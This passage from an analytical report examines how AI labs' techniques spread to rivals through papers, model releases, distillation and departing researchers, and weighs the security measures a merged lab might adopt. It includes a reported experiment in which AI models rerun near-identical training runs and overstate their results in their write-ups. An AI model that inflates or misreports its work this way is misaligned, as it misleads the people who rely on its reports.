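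If the people who spoke to Reuters are right, the recruits brought the prototype forward by years, which is far more additional leakage than any of the AI cases suggests. But the recruits could not supply the mirrors or the manufacturing experience that a useful machine needs.

### What ordinary companies report

The TEA laser and EUV machines may be extreme cases. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew how a new product or process worked within about a year.

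Making a copy takes longer. In a Yale survey, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked companies how long they would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to affect the market. For a major unpatented new process, the typical answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries and under six months in only two. DeepSeek roughly matched o1 in a little over four months, which would be exceptionally fast by these standards, though the survey didn't measure copying in quite the same way.

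Levin and colleagues also asked how effective different channels are for learning about a competitor's technology, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Channel | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Licensing | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
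| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Patent disclosures | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

On average, then, companies found hiring about as useful as reading and less useful than doing their own research, but industries differed widely. Hiring was the best way to learn about new processes in one group of 43 industries, where it scored 5.1, and the worst in another group of 19, where it scored 2.4. These groups fit the data only loosely.

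Industries that rated hiring highly also tended to rate publications and conversations highly. We would expect this if new employees help a company use what it reads, as in the version of the first section's model where a rival needs both. It could also mean that people in some industries talk more freely. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers talk to competitors because much of the specialised know-how they need is unpublished, and working it out themselves can be slow and expensive.

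The ratings don't measure how many months a recruit saves. Levin and colleagues also left out firms without publicly traded securities, and so missed many of the start-ups that departing employees create or join.

### How closely AI resembles the laser

One British group built what it believed was a perfect copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. AI developers, by contrast, can copy software exactly, so a copied training program should behave almost identically on similar chips. The copy includes every setting, even those whose importance its developers never noticed. A departing researcher who takes no files may forget such settings or never have known about them. For this kind of know-how, published or stolen code could be more useful to a rival than a new employee.

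Collins divides the know-how that scientists pass on in person into five kinds, four of which have plausible counterparts in AI. The fifth covers abilities that people use without knowing how they do it, such as speaking their native language, and it played no major part in the sapphire case.

| Kind of know-how | Laser or sapphire | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed, or cut for lack of space | Details missing from the laser papers | The update limit missing from DeepSeek's first R1 paper |
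| The expert doesn't realise the learner needs telling | The very short thread | A non-default setting in PPO |
| Someone has to show it | The right amount of grease | Spotting a failing run from its charts |
| The expert doesn't know it matters | The laser's short top lead | An unnoticed default in training code |

A good team can find settings like these by experiment, and feedback is often quick because small training runs can finish in hours or days and a lab can run many at once. But quick feedback isn't always enough. The Glasgow team tried 20 ways of suspending one sapphire crystal in three weeks and couldn't tell whether the fault lay in their technique or in the crystal. They then learned that the Russians had been wrong about the crystal's quality.

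Open-weight models and shared tests make that problem much easier to solve in AI. ByteDance knew what score DeepSeek had reached with the same base model, so it could rule out a weak starting model as the reason for its poor first result. Havrilla and colleagues had no such score to compare with their modest gains in early 2024.

Very large training runs are more like the laser. Ten two-day experiments run one after another take less than three weeks, but ten runs as long as Meta's 33-day run for OPT-175B would take 11 months. No lab could casually repeat a run costing a billion dollars. Some faults may also appear only at full scale, when thousands of chips work together for weeks. Few people have seen such faults, and a newcomer won't learn to recognise them from small experiments.

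A company can gain this experience without hiring the originator's staff, as DeepSeek apparently did by training its own large models before R1. A newcomer with plenty of chips but no such experience would be in much the same position as the British physicists, and could save months by hiring someone who had already fixed a failing full-scale training run.

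## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases range from ByteDance's eight-week copy of R1's method to China's unfinished EUV machine. They differ in what the followers could read, what they could test and whom they hired.

| Technique and follower | What was public | How the follower learned | Replication lag | People who moved | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: DeepMind and Meta | Paper, paid access | Paper, open tools | 7 months (Gopher, kept private) to 23 (OPT-175B) | One known move to DeepMind, effect unclear | Some rivals were already building large models |
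| GPT-3: Anthropic | Paper, paid access | Founders' experience | About 13 months (a guess) | Founders had helped build it | A new company had to find money and chips |
| o1 before release: all rivals | Rumours, related papers | Nobody succeeded | No rival model in almost 10 months | At least two joined Anthropic, neither credited on o1 | Leavers had little time and perhaps little knowledge of the method |
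| o1 after release: DeepSeek | The model, two charts, sample reasoning | Its own experiments | 4 months | None known | Related work was under way; disputed distillation |
| o1's abilities: a university-led team | Paid access | Training on o1's answers | About 10 weeks | None known | Copied the ability without the method |
| R1's reinforcement learning: ByteDance | Weights and paper | Paper, its own experiments | 8 weeks | None known | Maths only, on a small model |
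| Reasoning models: Meta | R1's recipe, ByteDance's code | Published methods, hiring | 19 months after o1-preview | Seven from OpenAI, three central to o1 | New money, chips and management |
| TEA laser: British laboratories | Journal articles | Visits, calls, exchanges | Some still trying after about 18 months | Longer stays in 4 of 12 transfers | Some authors held back details |
| EUV lithography: China | Parts of older machines | Hiring, reverse engineering | Not yet matched | Former ASML engineers built the prototype | No record of progress before the hiring |

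The cases with the most recruits have some of the longest lags, partly because companies hire people when they can't learn what they want from papers. Comparing lags therefore can't measure how much recruits add, though it does help identify the techniques that spread without them.

### What the fast copies have in common

DeepSeek and ByteDance had five advantages: a visible result to aim for, a compact idea, ingredients that were already published, an easy, automatic way to check success, and enough computing power. Each of the slower followers lacked at least one. The ratings below are rough judgements.

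| Case | Visible result | Compact idea | Ingredients in print | Cheap check | Enough compute or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's method at ByteDance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| o1 after release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at several labs |
| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Only at a few labs |
| o1 before release | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, at several labs |
| TEA laser | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
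| EUV lithography | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The two o1 rows are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. The technique was the same, and much of the relevant research was in print by mid-2024. The biggest change in September 2024 was that everyone could see the result, and rivals that had produced nothing in almost ten months of rumours began releasing reasoning models within ten weeks. Visibility seems to have mattered a great deal, though other things changed too, such as DeepSeek finishing a much stronger base model that December.

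*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once someone had broken it. Its other example is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. AlphaFold 2 also fits the pattern in that a computer can compare a predicted protein shape with one that biologists have already measured.

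A compact idea leaves fewer things to try, so a lab can test "reward correct final answers" in a few experiments. An EUV machine, by contrast, needs a light source, mirrors and many other parts to work together, and mastering only one of them isn't enough to make chips.

A team that can check its results automatically can search for missing know-how by experiment. Laser builders could tell at once whether a laser worked, but trying a hundred variations was expensive. Teams trying to replicate GPT-3 needed weeks of training for each full-sized attempt.

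Computing power limits how fast even a perfectly informed rival can move. Epoch AI notes that a company that learned all of a model's secrets on the day of its release might still need a three-month training run to use them. If the total lag is four months, a recruit who arrived after the release could save at most about one month. In the same essay, Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers with far less computing power than the leaders, use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. Evidently, they still have to find out what works on their own systems, whatever they learn from rivals.

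These conditions tend to occur together, so six cases aren't enough to determine how much each one contributes. The cases better support a rough prediction that a technique meeting all five conditions will probably reach well-equipped rivals within months, regardless of which researchers change jobs.

### The secrets nobody counts

The techniques in these cases fall into three groups by observability.

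| What outsiders can observe | Examples from the cases | How rivals learned it |
|---|---|---|
| The technique's effect is obvious to users | Models that reason at length before answering | From the release |
| Clues in the model's behaviour narrow down the method | Training on problems with checkable answers | By inference and experiment |
| Almost nothing | DeepSeek's unusual update limit; which training runs failed | From later publication, or not at all |

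Nearly all the evidence of fast copying concerns the top two rows. The techniques in the bottom row may be just as valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a hypothetical thief who obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it publicly. The thief would not have had a finished model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterward. A hidden technique that lasts for several generations of models could be worth more than a famous one that rivals copy within months.

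The average lag in any collection of known cases will tend to be too short because of selection. Journalists and researchers write about techniques that rivals have copied, but outsiders can't include techniques that remain secret because they don't know about them.

The bias from counting only techniques that have already been copied can be large. Suppose a lab has 20 valuable techniques, and rivals work out ten of them after four months and the other ten after two years. Someone who surveys the copies one year after the lab started using all 20 will find ten, with an average lag of four months. The average for all 20 is 14 months. The survey leaves out every technique that took longer than a year to copy, though it is right about the ones it includes.

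Hidden techniques mostly become known when their owners decide to reveal them. We know about the TEA laser's roughly two years of secrecy because the Canadian military eventually announced the laser, and we know about DeepSeek's update limit because DeepSeek included it in a revised paper. An AI lab that never publishes may leave no such record.

The same problem hides the effect of departures, because recruits have the most to add when outsiders can't see the technique. If a new employee brings a trick that makes training 5% cheaper, the public sees at most a slightly better model and can't separate the trick's effect from the company's other progress. So the lack of famous cases in which a departing researcher gave away a hidden technique is weak evidence that this seldom happens.

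The selection of cases also creates a bias in the other direction. Scholars studied the TEA laser because it was hard to copy, and reporters wrote about EUV lithography because so much depends on it, so neither is a typical technology. A study could get a fairer sample by starting with a lab's internal list of techniques from some past date and tracing when each rival acquired each one. Only the labs could supply such a list, perhaps in confidence to a government or an auditor once the techniques were out of date.

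### How far open models trail closed ones

Measures of whole models avoid part of this problem, because testers don't need to know which techniques a model uses. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) similarly uses an index from Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of the tasks models can complete.

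Others test particular skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry does the same for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source | Date or period | Test | Lag of the best open models |
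|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
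| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Many benchmarks | 93 days |

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model could count as having caught up while its estimated score was still lower. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

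Public benchmarks probably also overstate how good open models are, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 estimated a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some of that difference may come from how the private tests are run. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work less well than the original.

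The lag also depends on the kind of task. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. On short hacking tasks, AISI found it about level with a Claude model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but a follower could plausibly match a leader's test scores well before it can finish long tasks as well as the leader does.

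Even the date of the measurement changes the answer. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December, with no better open model available, Raschka counted 93 days. If each new open model is L days behind at release and a new one arrives every T days, the average lag over time is

L + T/2.

With L = 64 and T = 60, the average is 94 days, so a lag measured on release day and a daily average can differ by a month even when both are based on the same facts about the models.

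The sources disagree about the trend. Epoch AI's average gap grew slightly, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks also found a growing gap since R1 came out in January 2025. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months in 2025, had since narrowed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag on the Artificial Analysis index shrinking from almost 10 months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, to between 2 and 3.5 months. Starting dates explain some of the disagreement. R1 came out less than a month after V3 but was only 130 days behind, so a trend that starts with V3 looks very different from one that starts with R1.

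For a merger of American labs, the gap between countries may matter more than the one between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. In Raschka's December comparison, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can recruit from OpenAI and Anthropic far more easily than Moonshot can, which suggests that access to recruits doesn't determine who catches up first. But the American companies that have hired most heavily from their rivals mostly keep their best models closed, so a ranking of open models leaves those models out.

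These measures are good evidence of how long a leading lab can expect to have a clearly better product than its closest followers, but they can't show whether a follower caught up through distillation, better data or an entirely different technique. Knowledge also flows both ways. Epoch AI notes that the leading labs read the academic literature and can copy open models. The gap could therefore stay at four months whether a great deal or very little leaks in each direction.

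### Why a short lag doesn't make departures harmless

The measured lags already include the effect of researchers who change jobs. In the simple model from the first section, the lag we observe is W = 1/(a + d), where a is the rate at which other channels deliver a technique and d is the rate for departures. What we want is 1/a, the lag if nobody moved. If s is the share of techniques that reach the rival through a departing researcher first, then

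lag without departures = W/(1 − s),

and the time that departures save is Ws/(1 − s). An observed lag of four months fits very different values.

| Share arriving first through departures | Lag without departures | Time saved by departures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 months | None |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 0.4 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 4 months |

Nobody knows what share of leakage comes from departing researchers. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that several factors matter at least as much as distillation in helping Chinese companies follow American ones. Toner named genuine innovation and also warned that hacking and insiders could give Chinese companies access to American know-how.

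Departing researchers' share of the leakage may be close to zero for DeepSeek, whose known authors include nobody from OpenAI. Four months would then be a fair estimate of how long such a company needs on its own, but not of how long it would need if a merger sent it recruits for the first time. If departing researchers began to bring techniques as fast as all the other channels combined, the expected lag would fall from four months to two.

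The measures also compare only released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI points out that the leading closed labs don't always release their most capable systems. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it and a follower releases its own at once, a measured lag of four months is really a lag of seven. As with GPT-3, someone who left during that gap could tell a rival about the model before its release.

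Limited releases make the cases even harder to compare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that anyone could download a Chinese model with strong abilities of this kind. The paper doesn't attribute this to a leak from Anthropic. OpenAI had also put GPT-5.5 on sale in April, and AISI had found a similarly large jump in hacking ability in that model, so Zhipu, the Chinese model's developer, had at least one other example to learn from.

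Finally, a few months can be most of a leader's advantage. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a leader with a 4.4-month lead has models that can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as a follower's can. If a departing researcher shortened that lead by one month, the ratio would fall to 1.53. That might matter little to an ordinary customer but could matter a lot to a government counting on the lead to prepare for new dangers.

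AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders of computer systems. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during the head start that Mythos Preview gave them. Defenders would have had a fifth less time if a comparable open model had arrived after four months instead of five.

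## If labs stop publishing and releasing their models

The fast copies all started from something the original lab had made public. DeepSeek had OpenAI's charts and sample reasoning, and ByteDance had DeepSeek's paper and weights. A merged lab under government supervision might publish no papers, sell no access and release no weights. Rivals would then probably learn its techniques more slowly, and departing researchers would account for a larger share of what leaked.

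### How far the channels have already narrowed

Labs have been disclosing less even without a merger. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's architecture and main training settings. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, describes the training data only in general terms, as public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and trainers. Google DeepMind has embargoed some of its papers for six months. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, and Anthropic strengthened its protection of Claude's raw chains of thought in October.

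Access to the best models has narrowed too. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. In September, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Labs could go further and never release their best models at all. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Her account draws on more than two dozen sources. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that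 keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back. Neither reply commits the company to withholding its models. The employees are worried about safety, but keeping a model internal would also prevent rivals from querying or distilling it.

Even so, a lab can reveal what a model can do without releasing it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other maths problems. Anyone can read these results, but they give rivals less guidance than o1's charts, which showed that more reinforcement learning kept improving the model. A rival that reads the Riemann proof learns that a much better model is possible, but not whether the improvement came from data, rewards or size.

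A merger of American labs also wouldn't stop others from publishing. Chinese labs released most of the papers and code used to reproduce R1, and they could keep learning from one another.

### How secrecy changes the value of a departure

In the first section's illustrative model, a rival would wait 4 months on average without departures and 3 months with them, so departures saved one month. Suppose the lab stops publishing and releasing its models, and the other channels slow to one delivery in 24 months. Departures stay at one in 12. The expected wait is now

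1/(1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months,

compared with 24 months if nobody left. Departures save the rival 16 months where they had saved one. They are also the first source to deliver the technique in two cases out of three, up from one in four.

The secrecy still helps the lab, because the rival waits 8 months instead of 3. Total leakage falls, even though departing researchers add more to it than they did before. But a lab that closed every other channel and did nothing about departures would lose two-thirds of the 24-month lead it could have had.

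The result is sensitive to how often researchers leave, which a merger could increase or decrease. The table below uses invented rates throughout. In it, channels other than departures take 4 months on average for an open lab and 24 months for a closed one.

| Average time for departures alone to deliver the technique | Wait, open lab | Saved by departures | Wait, closed lab | Saved by departures |
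|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (many people leave) | 1.7 months | 2.3 months | 2.7 months | 21.3 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 1 month | 8 months | 16 months |
| 48 months (leavers know little) | 3.7 months | 0.3 months | 16 months | 8 months |

If ending publication and model releases quadrupled the rate at which researchers left the lab, its techniques would reach the rival in 2.7 months. That is slightly sooner than if the lab had stayed open and kept its staff.

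These figures assume that a recruit alone is enough. If the rival needs both a recruit and some other source, such as a paper, it must wait for whichever comes later. That wait averages 24 + 12 − 8 = 28 months for the closed lab, compared with 13 for the open one, so secrecy makes each recruit less useful. The rival probably needs only the recruit to copy a single training setting. It might need another source for a large training system, or for an idea it won't fund until it has seen a working model.

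### Rediscovering a technique without seeing it

The 24-month figure is a guess, and it depends heavily on independent discovery, which no lab can prevent. AI systems that do research could make it much faster.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could rediscover a training method recently published by human researchers. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye chose two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had never seen the SDPO paper. They gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and told it to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline.

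On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and counted only the part that fell within the rules, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already knew. According to Owen's full report on the experiment (2026), Fable 5 achieved only 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

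Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance, and their write-ups overstated their results. A rival using such systems would need people who can tell a real gain from a lucky run. Experienced recruits can do that even if they know none of their former employer's secrets.

Newer models did better, but they had the advantage of knowing about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. None of the models matched the paper's result, even when Owen and Bye gave them its text.

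Astra was roughly like a recruit who remembers how a method works but has no code. Remembering the method seems to have helped, but Astra is also a stronger model than Sol, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much it helped. Fable 5.1's failure suggests that a correct tip can be of little use to a team that can't get the method working. Similarly, British physicists who had good descriptions of the TEA laser still failed to build one.

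One method and a few models are a small sample, and a real rival would have human researchers and a much larger budget. A separate test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged that the agents made little progress on the questions. If engineering is the easier part to automate, a recruit's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing should stay valuable longer than their skill at building them. Owen and Bye's results fit this less well, because models that already had the idea still struggled to implement it.

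AI may do better at research that a program can score. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The researchers chose this task partly because it gives quick feedback, but they aren't confident that labs would use the resulting methods in real training.

For now, a rival can't buy computing time and have AI find the techniques a closed lab keeps secret. That could change soon, since Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. If AI cut a rival's average wait without researcher departures from 24 months to 6, departures at the same rate would shorten that wait by 2 months instead of 16.

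### The case for locking down algorithmic secrets

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired a few months earlier, made the best-known case for much stricter secrecy. He argued that better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as more computing power, and roughly triple the value of a given amount of compute each year. The leading labs had largely stopped publishing, so he expected American companies to move years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their methods secret. He thought getting those secrets could help China as much as making a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

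Aschenbrenner thought the labs were giving this advantage away. Thousands of employees had access to important secrets, with almost no vetting, and a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million. But he considered the problem solvable, because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, and the lab could vet them and watch them closely. He pointed to trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could explain it to a competitor in an hour. He argued that protection against a determined state would need the government's help and would leave staff with much less freedom to quit.

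At a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If that whole gap came from algorithms, it would be equivalent to having about 1.9 times as much compute (3^(7/12)). That lead is valuable but far smaller than the one Aschenbrenner hoped secrecy would create.

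Critics reply that Chinese labs caught up anyway. Open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, though Aschenbrenner expected them to fall far behind. DeepSeek has made its own advances in model design, and distillation lets rivals learn from a model's outputs without knowing the secret methods used to build it.

But the labs never adopted the protections Aschenbrenner wanted, so the reply doesn't show that those protections would have failed. He also predicted that the American lead would disappear if secrets kept leaking, and a rival that had stolen secrets would look much like one that had done its own research. The cases in this report suggest that his remedy was incomplete. DeepSeek apparently matched o1 without anyone from OpenAI, after seeing what o1 could do. Stricter vetting of OpenAI's staff wouldn't have prevented that, though keeping o1 internal might have delayed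 it. Trading firms have an advantage here because they sell no product that a competitor can query.

Aschenbrenner's answer to the slowdown caused by secrecy fits a merged lab better than separate companies. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security risks losing to a competitor that doesn't, even if the country would benefit from every company accepting it. A merged lab would have no domestic competitor, but its research would still be slower, and it could still lose ground to labs abroad.

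### What stricter security would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND describe in detail five security levels for protecting algorithmic insights. Each level adds to the protections of the one before and is designed to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop | Limits on what staff can learn | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | None beyond ordinary access controls | Little |
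| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Little |
| 3 | A criminal group with $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements | Noticeable; no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | A state-backed operation with 100 people and $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people must approve the most sensitive access | Travel approval, reviews of publications, remote work only from approved places |
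| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one | Security clearances, no remote work, perhaps living on site |

RAND's experts agreed that the most important protection is compartments, which are sets of information that only named people may see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how it affects the company's secret training recipe. With no compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the team's leader gives Chen only a summary of how the recipe responds to different data. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe prepares the summary, and a monitoring system records the transfer. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe.

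The same example shows how compartments would reduce marginal leakage. If Chen resigned from a company with no compartments, a new employer could get the whole recipe. From level 2 upwards, it would get only Chen's own work and the summary. But the people who invented the recipe would still know it, and they are the people a rival would most want to recruit.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts whether each kind of attack was feasible, converted their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, and based the levels partly on those scores. The experts were most worried about attacks that work through people. They considered former employees easy to exploit, along with exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because such attacks depend on the defender's mistakes and need little skill. Most of the experts came from security and only one had expertise in AI research, so the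 group was better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much a rival could do with them.

The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many labs may already meet them. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors do. The experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures justified the burden they would place on research. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against foreign states, while some from cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or good value.

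Level 5 is especially awkward for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. If the people improving a model's data can't talk to those designing its rewards, the lab may never find improvements that depend on both. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem when secrecy around o1 made it harder for teams to work together. Levels 4 and 5 might also require government help, for example with clearances, and a merged lab could probably get that help more easily than a private company.

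### Who would leave a merged lab, and with what

People who object to working closely with the state would probably be among the first to leave, as jhallard predicts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes opposing Google's AI deal with the Pentagon while he worked there, though Google signed it anyway. People who leave for this reason would not necessarily take much knowledge to a rival. Most of the safety researchers known to have left OpenAI before o1's release don't appear in the model's credits, and someone who resigns over military work seems unlikely to join a lab with close ties to another country's armed forces.

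The strictest security rules would force out a different group. Level 5 limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country and excludes routine sharing with foreign staff. If a merged American lab adopted that rule, some researchers from China and elsewhere would lose access to their own projects, including methods they helped invent. Chinese labs might be eager to hire them, as China's EUV project hired former ASML engineers. The rule could therefore increase leaks, unless the lab found these researchers other work that gave them a reason to stay.

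Large reorganisations can prompt colleagues to leave together. In 2026 Jeff Dean, who had been Google's chief scientist, left with three other leading researchers, Oriol Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, to found the start-up Discovery Loop. Xiao's report for the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) links the departures to long-running conflicts between DeepMind and Google's other divisions over products and resources. Google also reorganised DeepMind's leadership, moving Demis Hassabis from chief executive to chairman and putting Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of daily operations. A forced merger would disrupt several labs in this way at once.

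Google kept a connection to the people who left. Its parent company, Alphabet, became a founding investor in Discovery Loop, and Google Cloud provides the start-up's computing. Xiao suggests that the departures may therefore have hurt DeepMind more than the rest of the company. A government could likewise fund researchers who refused to join a merged lab, to give them less reason to go abroad. But it would then be paying for work outside the single supervised body it wanted to create.

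If enough people leave for the same employer, they can defeat compartments between them. In the earlier example of a method with ten unpublished pieces, seven recruits who each had a 30% chance of knowing any given piece had a 42% chance of knowing all ten between them. If compartments cut each person's chance to 10%, the same seven would bring 5.2 pieces on average, and their chance of having the full set would fall to about 0.15%. But 30 recruits would bring

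10 × (1 − 0.9^30) = 9.6 pieces,

with a 65% chance of having all ten. These percentages are as invented as before, but a group of 30 is not far-fetched. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to move to Microsoft together in 2023.

The merger would also remove many of the places researchers now go, since most people who leave DeepMind join a direct rival. Those who still wanted to leave would have to choose a start-up, a university, a foreign lab, an American company outside the merger, or another kind of work. Fewer people might leave, but a larger share of those who did could end up somewhere the government couldn't supervise.

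The timing of departures makes leakage harder to control. In jhallard's scenario, the first senior people resign within a month of a takeover, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the buildings and clearances for level 5 to take years. Staff who heard that the government planned to restrict resignations would also have a reason to leave before the rules took effect. The first people to leave would therefore take with them whatever they had learned before the compartments existed.

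Departing researchers' knowledge would go out of date. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then after 12 months a recipe from the day of the merger would need about three times as much compute as the best new one. But a rival that could no longer read the lab's papers or test its models might have no better recipe.
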